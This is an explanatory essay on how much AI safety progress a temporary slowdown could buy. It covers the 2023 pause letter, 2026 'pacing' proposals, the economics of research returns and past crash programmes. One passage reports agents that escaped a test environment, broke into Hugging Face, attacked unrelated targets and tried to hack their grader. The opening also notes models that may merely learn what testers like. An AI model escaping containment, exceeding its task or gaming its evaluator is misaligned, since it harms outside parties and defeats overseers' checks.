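# How Much Safety Progress a Temporary Slowdown in AI Development Can Buy

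## What does it mean for a short slowdown to outweigh decades of ordinary work?

AI safety research is the study of how to build and run advanced AI systems without causing a catastrophe. Much of it is about alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended rather than similar ones. Other researchers work on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained model), tests for dangerous abilities, or ways to monitor and contain models whose aims nobody can yet be sure of. Capability research is work on making systems able to do more.

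Safety research won't necessarily keep pace with capabilities. More capable models sell, and a company can often see quickly whether a new training method has raised its scores. Safety is harder to measure, because a model that behaves well in tests may be well aligned or may have learned what testers like to see. By 2026 AI systems were also doing part of the work of building their successors, and nobody could assume that understanding of them would speed up at the same rate. Samuel Hammond, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said this automation takes away the time that slow human work used to leave between models, when researchers could probe the new system and everyone else could harden their software against it. He thought that time was already shrinking in the summer of 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator, could not measure how well models worked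 on their own beyond 13 hours.

One response is a slowdown, which is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which AI capabilities advance, including a full halt. A pause is a slowdown in which some defined activity, such as training larger models, stops for a time. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI paused training of its model GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks in 2026. Pacing, a term from 2026, means limiting the rate of capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

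None of these makes any system safer by itself. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* usefully lists "capability restraint" and "safety progress" as separate factors in developing AI safely. Restraint provides time, which may or may not lead to greater safety, and people who agree about the danger disagree widely about how much safety a given amount of time would produce.

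Safety progress here means a fall in the probability of catastrophe from building or deploying an AI system of a given capability. An ordinary year means the safety progress researchers make in one year at the level of effort they would give without a slowdown or a crisis. The claim is that a slowdown of a year or two can produce more safety progress than many ordinary years, say twenty or thirty.

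Suppose that building a certain system today would carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that research at the usual pace lowers that figure by half a percentage point a year. A one-year slowdown that lowered it to 10 per cent would achieve as much as 20 ordinary years. But if the usual pace were only a fiftieth of a point a year, a slowdown worth 20 ordinary years would lower the risk only from 20 per cent to 19.6. A slowdown can therefore be worth decades of ordinary research and barely reduce the risk, if that research achieves very little. When ordinary research achieves a lot, even a slowdown worth a few years of it can reduce the risk substantially. Anyone deciding whether to slow down presumably cares about how much the risk falls.

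### Three claims that people run together

Some people who say that a short slowdown could be worth decades mean that a year of intense work, with many more people, chips and money, achieves more than many years of slack work. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Zvi quotes, listed things that slower development would be good for, most of which involve more intense effort: much better interpretability, outside auditors with plenty of practice, stronger control mechanisms, deep investigations of single incidents of bad AI behaviour, and a great deal of AI labour pointed at ambitious alignment projects.

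The claim about effort does not by itself justify a slowdown, because a company could increase its safety effort without delaying its releases. One measure under discussion in 2026, a minimum share of computing power for safety work, would push companies to do that. In practice, a slowdown helps because it gives the extra effort time to produce results before the dangerous system arrives, and because it frees staff and chips that companies would otherwise use to race.

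Others mean that a year spent studying advanced systems is worth more than many years without them, even if the number of researchers never changes. The point came up in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes at length. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that the armchair research of earlier years, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had been worse than useless because it fostered dead ends that went on confusing the field. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction that alignment research later took. If Belrose is right, a year with real systems is worth a great many early years because the early years were worth almost nothing. Belrose also concluded that if researchers learn most from advanced models, a halt that keeps such models from them does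 damage. The claim about advanced systems therefore supports a slowdown only once researchers have systems worth studying.

The remaining claim is that a year's delay gives legislatures, regulators, security teams and the public time to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society "more time to prepare". Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, wanted to spread the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This claim depends more on calendar time and less on research effort, since a parliament does not pass a law ten times faster because ten times as many people want it. Very long estimates fit naturally with this claim but also appear elsewhere, as in *We're not ready*, which suggests that the right total of paused time could be decades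 or more.

A slowdown can provide more research effort, a more advanced system to study, or time for legislators without providing all three. A leading company that quietly holds back its best model for six months, and puts its staff to work on it, gets the effort and the advanced system, but legislators may not know that anything has happened. A halt in 2023 would have given legislators time but left researchers with nothing better than GPT-4 to examine. Evidence that a slowdown would provide one of these benefits therefore lends little support to the claim that it would provide the others, and in much of the public argument since 2023, people have answered a claim that their opponents were not making.

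### From the six-month letter to "pacing"

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Signatories including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research, or on systems already on the market.

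The letter's signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols. Outsiders would audit the protocols, which would have to be strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. That is a lot to do in six months, and the letter contains no argument that six months would be enough.

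Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need longer than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not stop anything. It might also make things worse, because chips would keep improving, so capabilities could jump when training resumed (an overhang), and less careful developers would ignore the pause and catch up with more careful ones.

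The debate led to a proposal called the "surgical pause". Its supporters asked when a pause of a given length, such as six months, would be most useful. They would pause just before dangerous AI arrives, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to experiment on, and stay paused for almost as long as the front-runner's lead over its rivals. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could slow down for nearly two years and still come first. This is called "burning a lead". But people may not recognise the right moment or know how long the lead is, and the proposal's supporters could only advise caution about both. David Manheim, who took part in the debate and wanted a pause that would last until a regulator was in place, came away persuaded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, since people who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing.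 That is somewhat encouraging, because evidence can settle disagreements about predictions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the 2023 letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

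This is a good objection to one of the three claims. It bears on the value of having advanced systems to study, but has little bearing on institutions, which were a large part of the answer the 2023 signatories had already given. A government could have started on an auditing regime in 2023 without a deceptive model to practise on, though it might well have designed the wrong kind of regime.

By September 2026, Amodei thought the picture was "totally different". Current models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Two developments had also made the matter urgent. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models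 and code. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The essay's central claim is Amodei's belief that slowing down "could greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to advance alignment. The claim doesn't include an estimate of the reduction or a comparison with decades of ordinary work. The two developments are reasons to think that the danger is near, but they are little help in estimating how much a year of research would reduce it. Mint's *Anthropic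 CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists four areas from the essay to work on during the extra time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Three steps were meant to secure that time: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments, China above all.

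Before Amodei's call for a slowdown, Anthropic had called in early June for slowing or suspending development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition for the means to pace automated AI development. Their request was limited to "the option to buy time", as quoted in Reece (2026). Dean Ball, who signed the petition, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than that of summer 2026. So a supporter of pacing and a supporter of the 2023 letter might both call for a slowdown but disagree about whether AI should progress faster next year than this year.

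Rivals responded quickly, and the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. It is doubtful that these statements commit anyone to much. Altman took on the first of the three steps, and Musk's three words contain no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself.

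Governments were less receptive to the idea of a slowdown. Days before the essay appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. President Trump then rejected the slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

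Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Zvi's reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the worry about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that excludes China, and asks whether Amodei would favour one that included everybody. The question is fair. Anyone who thinks a universal pause would still be undesirable must hold that the extra safety is not worth the benefits forgone, which is a judgement about how much safety the time would produce.

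### What the answer depends on

How much safety progress a slowdown produces depends on four quantities. One is how much safety effort increases. It may hardly change if capability researchers spend the slowdown preparing their next training run, but it could grow several times over if they and their chips move to safety work.

The value of a slowdown also depends on how much progress extra research effort produces. Doubling the number of researchers seldom doubles the number of discoveries, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. The date of the slowdown matters too, if Amodei's comparison with bacteria is fair. The same year of work would have taught researchers far less in 2023 than in 2026, and might teach them even more in 2028, provided they still control the systems by then.

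The last quantity is how much time a slowdown gains, which may be much less than its nominal length. Rivals can carry on, and an overhang can speed up progress afterward and cancel much of the delay. Amodei wrote of a year or two, assuming that others would slow down too. A company acting alone could gain far less. CA23 (2026) judged in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic would probably have less than a month of lead to give up.

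## How could one year of effort match thirty?

A slowdown of a year or two can be worth decades only if researchers can make up for missing time with extra effort. Economists who study innovation have a standard way of describing that exchange. They suppose that the pace of research depends on effort raised to some power:

progress per year = k × E^λ

E is the effort, in people, money or computing power, and k is a constant for how productive that effort is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel effort, or how much research speeds up when more people or machines work on it at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

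Suppose a slowdown multiplies safety effort by m, and each year of it then produces m^λ ordinary years of progress. For one year to match thirty, m^λ must equal 30, so m must equal 30^(1/λ). Effort would have to rise 30-fold if λ is 1, about 93-fold if λ is 0.75, and 900-fold if λ is 0.5.

| λ | Rise in effort needed to do 30 ordinary years' work in one year | Rise needed to do it in two years | Ordinary years' work done in one year at ten times the effort |
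|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30-fold | 15-fold | 10 |
| 0.75 | 93-fold | 37-fold | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 900-fold | 225-fold | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 4,930-fold | 871-fold | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 24 million-fold | 759,000-fold | 1.6 |

With λ at 0.5, a two-year slowdown needs only a quarter of the increase in effort that a one-year slowdown needs. Compressing the work into one year also takes more labour in total, since 900 times the usual effort for one year uses thirty times as many working years as the ordinary programme would over three decades. Nobody with decades to spare would choose to do that, but someone who expected dangerous systems within two years might.

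### Why extra researchers add less and less

Economists usually put λ below one, mainly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this "stepping on toes". Duplication can happen by accident, as when two people independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or on purpose, as when rival firms race for one patent. AI companies that keep their safety results to themselves presumably duplicate work too.

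The last people to join a field may also be less productive than earlier ones. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives this as one reason why doubling research spending may not double the research done. This may be less of a problem in a slowdown than in an ordinary hiring drive. If AI companies moved their capability researchers to safety work, many of the newcomers would be very able, though they would still have a lot to learn.

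Adding people also makes a project harder to coordinate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks proposed what is now called Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and the people who train them have to stop their own work to do it. Everyone also has more colleagues to consult. If each person must coordinate with every other, 30 people form 435 pairs and 900 people form more than 404,000. Managers divide people into teams to avoid this, but the teams still have to fit their work together. Brooks thought the law an oversimplification, and it is about projects that are already late. The same problems still matter in a one-year slowdown, because if newcomers take three months to become useful, a quarter of the year has gone.

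The business scholars Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call the general disadvantage of rushing "time compression diseconomies". In their example, MBA students on a one-year course may learn less than students on a two-year course, even if the school doubles every input except time. For research, the idea is that spending at a steady rate produces more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long. The formula gives the same result whenever λ is below one. When λ is 0.75, halving the time and doubling the rate loses 16 per cent of the progress, and when λ is 0.5, it loses 29 per cent.

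Dierickx and Cool judged that crash research programmes are typically less effective than slower ones with the same total budget. But supporters of a slowdown want to raise the budget enormously, and they can accept a poor return on each dollar if the total is large enough.

The penalty may also be less common than Dierickx and Cool supposed. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and found it in only 12 per cent of them. In about 88 per cent, going faster would have cut costs, and finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on the average project. Most of these firms apparently had a good deal of slack. The study is weak evidence about compressing thirty years of research into one, because finishing an oil project a month early is a much smaller change. It is better evidence that organisations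 under no particular pressure often work more slowly than they could at no extra cost.

### How large is λ?

Most estimates of λ come from a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of productivity:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ describes how having more people work at the same time affects progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances and a field uses up its easier discoveries.

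Economists have great trouble telling the two apart because research effort and productivity have both risen fairly steadily for decades. That record fits equally well whether extra researchers help a lot and ideas quickly get harder to find, or extra researchers help little and ideas get harder to find slowly. In the American data that Erdil and colleagues studied, from 1948 to 2014, the logarithms of effort and productivity are so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 annual figures carry about as much information on λ as three independent ones would. Their best fit puts λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and they could not statistically rule out a λ of zero. A λ of zero would mean that research effort makes no difference, which nobody believes, so the result mainly shows how little we can learn from the data. A sudden jump in effort, as in a wartime crash programme, would be more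 informative.

Other researchers have still had to choose a number. Jones and Williams derived a lower bound of about 0.5 from cautious figures for the return on research and research spending as a share of output. They also cite an estimate of about 0.2 by the economist Samuel Kortum, which they distrust because it rests on patent counts that showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, has a default of 0.4 for software research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, an assumption taken from Bloom's work on research productivity.

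The lowest values of λ are hard to believe for a single organisation. If λ were 0.2 at every scale, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would make progress only four times as fast as one researcher working alone. At 0.4 it would be 16 times as fast, which still seems low. λ may well be higher for small groups than for a whole economy, and that would favour safety research, which is a small field. It could even exceed one. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, mentions that wages and patents in cities grow faster than population, with an exponent of about 1.15. But big cities grow over generations and attract inventive people, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a sudden surge in research effort.

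Experiments with AI agents may eventually give better answers. *Avalon-M1* also reports that scores on 24-hour tasks rose with diminishing returns as Anthropic scaled teams from one agent to a hundred. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel raised the average best score by 21 per cent on one task and did not raise it on another. These results do not give a value for λ, because they measure scores rather than the pace of progress.

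For safety research, values from about 0.4 to 0.8 seem defensible. This range is uncomfortably wide, because one year could match thirty with a 70-fold rise in effort at 0.8 but might need a nearly 5,000-fold rise at 0.4.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Adding people cannot speed up research without limit, although the formula implies that it can whenever λ is above zero. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join, they won't finish in ten minutes, because they must find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. Brooks made the same point using pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved.

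Serial work of this kind sets a minimum length for any programme. If a tenth of a thirty-year programme consists of steps that must follow one another, the programme takes at least three years however many people join. If extra effort makes everything else go 30 times as fast, the remaining 27 years shrink to about eleven months, for a total of 3.9 years. Finishing in one year would require a serial share below a thirtieth, even with unlimited help on the rest. If the serial steps make up a tenth of the programme and are spread evenly through it, a one-year slowdown can produce at most ten ordinary years of progress.

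Organisers can save some of this time by starting a two-year experiment before the slowdown begins and by choosing projects with few serial steps. Faster chips also shorten a long computation, though adding more chips may not.

Trammell adds that there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at once. A million of them help only if they can find different things to do, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. The limit depends on the tools and methods available at the time, and raising it is itself a research problem. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this limit has. That suggests a field as small as AI safety could usefully multiply its effort several times. It is weaker evidence that the field could make good use of a 900-fold increase, and hardly anyone has studied where the limit lies.

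Extra labor does little to speed up political institutions, so a year's slowdown gives legislators about one extra year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the difficulty with a scenario in which the twentieth century happens ten times faster and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

### Harder problems come later

Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

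Under Jones's formula, a slowdown needs no more effort than the table shows. How far a field gets depends on effort raised to the power λ, summed over time, so if λ is 0.75, one year at 93 times normal effort gets a field as far as thirty years at normal effort. Researchers face the same hard problems in either case.

Diminishing returns make the later years of a programme less valuable, which helps the case for a slowdown. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each ordinary year of research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. The risk falls to 12 per cent after ten years and 4.3 per cent after thirty, so the first ten years achieve slightly more than the next twenty. A one-year slowdown that managed only ten ordinary years of work would therefore deliver about half the benefit of thirty, and with λ at 0.75 it would need a 22-fold rise in effort instead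 of a 93-fold rise.

It is unclear whether AI safety follows this pattern. The figures from Bloom and colleagues cover steady percentage growth in measures such as crop yields and chip density, and nobody has a comparable series for the risk of catastrophe. The most important safety problems may also be the hardest and the last to be solved, in which case ten years' work could leave most of the risk in place.

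### How much could effort rise?

AI safety is a small field. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary of the field, estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. Longterm Wiki, a similar site, puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million for 2024. Both figures are second-hand, and the headcount covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates "several thousand people" when it includes the big AI companies and universities.

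A 30-fold increase from 1,100 people would mean 33,000 people and, if philanthropic funding grew in proportion, $3–4 billion a year. A 93-fold increase would mean about 102,000 people and $10–12 billion a year. Governments and large companies could afford either amount. A 900-fold increase would mean nearly a million people, which looks infeasible without AI systems as extra workers.

The result depends as much on the field's starting size as on its target size. If 4,000 people already work on AI safety, growing to 33,000 is only an eightfold rise. With λ at 0.75, those 33,000 people would do about five ordinary years' work in a year, compared with nearly thirteen if the field started at 1,100. A small field can more easily grow by a large multiple, but each ordinary year of its work probably achieves little.

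Ordinary effort in the field has also been growing, by about 25 per cent a year. If that continued, the field would complete thirty years' work at the 2025 level of effort in about ten calendar years with λ at 1, or thirteen and a half with λ at 0.5. So a slowdown "worth thirty years" at today's effort might save only ten or so calendar years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a calculation for technology as a whole that does allow for growth in ordinary research. It yields more than 300 years of progress in a decade, or thirty years for each year, but it requires research effort to grow fivefold every year, to almost ten million times its starting level.

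Hiring alone could not produce a 30-fold rise in safety effort within a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Even at that pace, a 30-fold rise takes between three and five years. A one-year surge would have to rely mostly on moving people who already work in AI into safety work, which a slowdown could make possible in a way that a bigger safety budget could not.

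The more a company already gives to safety, the less it could gain by moving people there. If safety gets 5 per cent of its staff and computing power, moving everything to safety multiplies the effort by 20. If safety gets 20 per cent, the effort can grow at most fivefold. With λ between 0.5 and 0.75, a year of total commitment would produce about two to nine ordinary years of progress inside that company. We lack good public figures for the safety share. Cunningham and colleagues list even the division of research spending between people and computing among the biggest unknowns about these companies.

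Computing power has to grow along with staff. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a combination of people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI systems, and weight each by its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If salaries made up the same share of spending on safety research, and that share stayed constant, 30 times as many people with no extra chips would raise total effort only about threefold.

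How much computing a pause frees therefore depends on which work it stops. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. A pause that stopped only the final runs might free a tenth of the chips and leave capability researchers with the rest.

### Better aim

Ordinary research can be misdirected as well as slow. Researchers with no deadline may choose problems that are easy to publish or that interest them, and Belrose complained that much of the work in the armchair years was misdirected. If only a third of ordinary safety research bears on the problems that will decide whether advanced AI is safe, and a slowdown leads researchers to drop the rest, progress could triple without any new researchers. One year would then match thirty if effort rose 22-fold at a λ of 0.75, or 100-fold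 at a λ of 0.5. The gain would be smaller if everyone crowded into the same few problems and duplicated one another's work.

This probably takes fewer resources than any other way of getting more safety progress from a short slowdown, but someone has to know which problems matter. If a hurried programme settles on the wrong approach, its extra people will pursue that approach faster. Variety among researchers offers some insurance against this, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

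## What did past crash programmes achieve, and what did they start from?

Crash programmes involve sudden jumps in effort, which are missing from the productivity figures behind most estimates of λ. In such a programme, a government or company gives one goal exceptional money, people and priority to reach it as fast as possible, and effort can rise many times over within a year or two. The best-known successes are the Manhattan Project, the wartime work on radar and penicillin, Apollo and the COVID-19 vaccines. Because these programmes succeeded, their speed-up is probably near the upper end of what to expect from a slowdown.

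### The atomic bomb

The physics behind the bomb already existed when the Manhattan Project began, though it was very new. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when bombarded with neutrons. Physicists soon realised that the neutrons released might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. By March 1940, American researchers had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 1 part in 140 of natural uranium (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). A bomb would need a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody had enough enriched uranium to test whether that was possible.

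By the autumn of 1941 the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb was producing enough fissile material. There were five candidate methods, three for separating uranium-235 and two for making plutonium. A peacetime programme would probably have compared them in the laboratory, built a pilot plant for the best one, and then built a factory. Gross and Sampat (2021) report in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency then in charge, instead planned pilot plants for all five methods at once. Engineers designed and started building the production plants before they could learn from the pilot plants what would go wrong. Two of the methods had failed by early 1943, but the others were well advanced by then, so paying for all five at once had saved time.

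The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945, three and a half years after President Roosevelt tentatively approved the project. It cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against a first estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Spending peaked at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its height, a workforce the report compares in size to that of the American car industry.

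Most of the Manhattan Project's spending evidently went into building and running enormous plants. OSRD's contracts for work on fission, which ended in September 1943, came to about $18 million, less than 1 per cent of the total. The rest also paid for the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, so these figures don't separate research exactly from production. Still, the project is better evidence that a country can speed up industrial production than that it can speed up discovery.

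### Radar, penicillin and the wartime research office

The bomb was one of dozens of projects that OSRD started. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, call its work "many moonshots pursued all at once". OSRD's forerunner began in June 1940 with eight people and no laboratories. The agency's yearly spending rose 23-fold, from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1941 to $142.5 million in 1943, and reached $167.5 million in 1945.

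OSRD could grow this fast because it paid universities and companies to move researchers they already had onto war problems. Contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing a contract. The agency also paid generous overheads, 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms, so that they would lend their best people (Gross and Sampat, *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, 2021). A slowdown that moved capability researchers into safety work would use the same method, and OSRD's example suggests that a 20-fold rise within two years is at least possible from a small base.

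Radar received more of OSRD's money than any other field. American researchers had a large head start because in the autumn of 1940 a British delegation brought them the cavity magnetron, the key component of their radar programme. OSRD put most of the work in a single building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), since a change to one part of a radar set could affect all the others. A second group, two miles away at Harvard, worked on jamming. The two groups tested their equipment against each other from the rooftops, so they could find faults without waiting for reports from the front.

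Electronics patents in Middlesex County, where MIT is, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war (Gross and Sampat, 2023, *America, Jump-Started*). This does not show that radar research went thirty times faster, because MIT's radar laboratory drew scientists and engineers from around the country and patents vary greatly in value. The rise is therefore not a direct measure of the kind of acceleration that supporters of a short slowdown hope for.

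Penicillin had the slowest start of these projects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but a decade passed before a group at Oxford purified the active substance. In the summer of 1941 the United States did not have enough penicillin to treat a single patient, and by the spring of 1942 it had enough for one. By D-Day, in June 1944, there was enough for the Allied forces, and in 1945 the American government stopped rationing it (Sampat, *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, 2022).

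Officials sped this up mainly by coordinating other people's work. OSRD's Committee on Medical Research persuaded drug companies to take part, passed findings between them and a government laboratory working on fermentation, and organised the clinical trials. The War Production Board then considered 175 potential producers and worked with 20. Even in wartime, the companies shared less than officials wanted, and Albert Elder, who coordinated the Board's programme, later said that a free exchange of information would have made progress faster.

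The committee's leaders had expected chemists to synthesise penicillin before anyone could grow it in bulk, and they put more of their research money into synthesis. That effort failed during the war. If they had funded only synthesis, there might have been very little penicillin on D-Day.

Of these cases, malaria research comes closest to supporting the claim that a year of intense work can match many ordinary ones. According to one history that Sampat cites, research in 1942 moved more than ten times as fast as in the previous decade. Researchers examined more than 14,000 compounds during the war in search of a better drug, but the best candidate, chloroquine, became a revolutionary treatment only after it ended. Soldiers instead took atabrine, which Americans had been able to buy since the early 1930s but which doctors feared was too toxic. Wartime researchers established that it was fairly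 safe and worked out the right dose, and malaria among the troops fell sharply by 1944. So the immediate benefit, which was large, came from testing a drug that already existed.

*The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) reports that the medical programme as a whole had mixed results during the war. But it was very cheap, with a total budget that would have paid for about four hours of American military operations. In the First World War, disease killed slightly more American servicemen than injuries did. In the Second, it killed 7 for every 100 who died of injuries. Some of that improvement must be due to medical progress between the wars rather than to the crash programme.

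### Apollo

Congress agreed to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put a man into space. That flight had shown that people could go into space and return. The Americans still needed a much larger rocket and a craft that could land on the Moon. The rocket, the Saturn V, accounted for $6.4 billion of the programme's eventual cost of $19.4 billion. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966 at $3 billion, or 2.2 per cent of federal spending. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after the programme was funded, including a long halt after the Apollo 1 fire.

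According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo cost an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars and the Manhattan Project $4 billion, yet Apollo took more than twice as long. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that even with ample money, much of the work must still be done in sequence. People's lives depended on Apollo, and engineers had to fly each stage of the programme before they could trust the next one.

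### The COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Scientists could begin designing vaccines almost at once because earlier researchers had done much of the work. Biologists had been developing medicines based on messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, since about 1990. After MERS, another coronavirus disease, appeared in 2012, American scientists found a way to stabilise the spike protein on the surface of the MERS virus so that the immune system learns to recognise the right shape. Vaccine designers used the same method in 2020.

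The American government launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership among the health and defence departments, other agencies and private companies, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. Most of the money came through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that had less than $3 billion available to spend from 2014 to 2018. By April 2021, BARDA's COVID-19 contracts totalled $26.5 billion, about three quarters of it for vaccines. That was more than 40 times its earlier yearly rate, though much of the money paid for factories and doses.

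A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a vaccine factory, because most candidate vaccines fail. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were running, and it supported eight vaccines of several types. Companies also began later trial phases before the earlier ones had finished. Money spent on a factory for a failed vaccine would have been wasted, but the loss would have been small compared with the cost of the pandemic, which Gross and Sampat cite as $16 trillion for the United States through 2021.

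The large trials of the first two vaccines still took from late July to November to produce results, because enough volunteers had to catch the disease first. Organisers could shorten that wait by recruiting more people, but they could not shorten the weeks between doses or the time side effects take to appear.

Warp Speed deserves limited credit for the first vaccine that American regulators authorised, which Pfizer and BioNTech made. Pfizer's contract was an agreement to buy doses and included no government money for development. The guaranteed sale reduced the company's risk, but Pfizer would presumably have moved quickly without it.

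### How long would ordinary work have taken?

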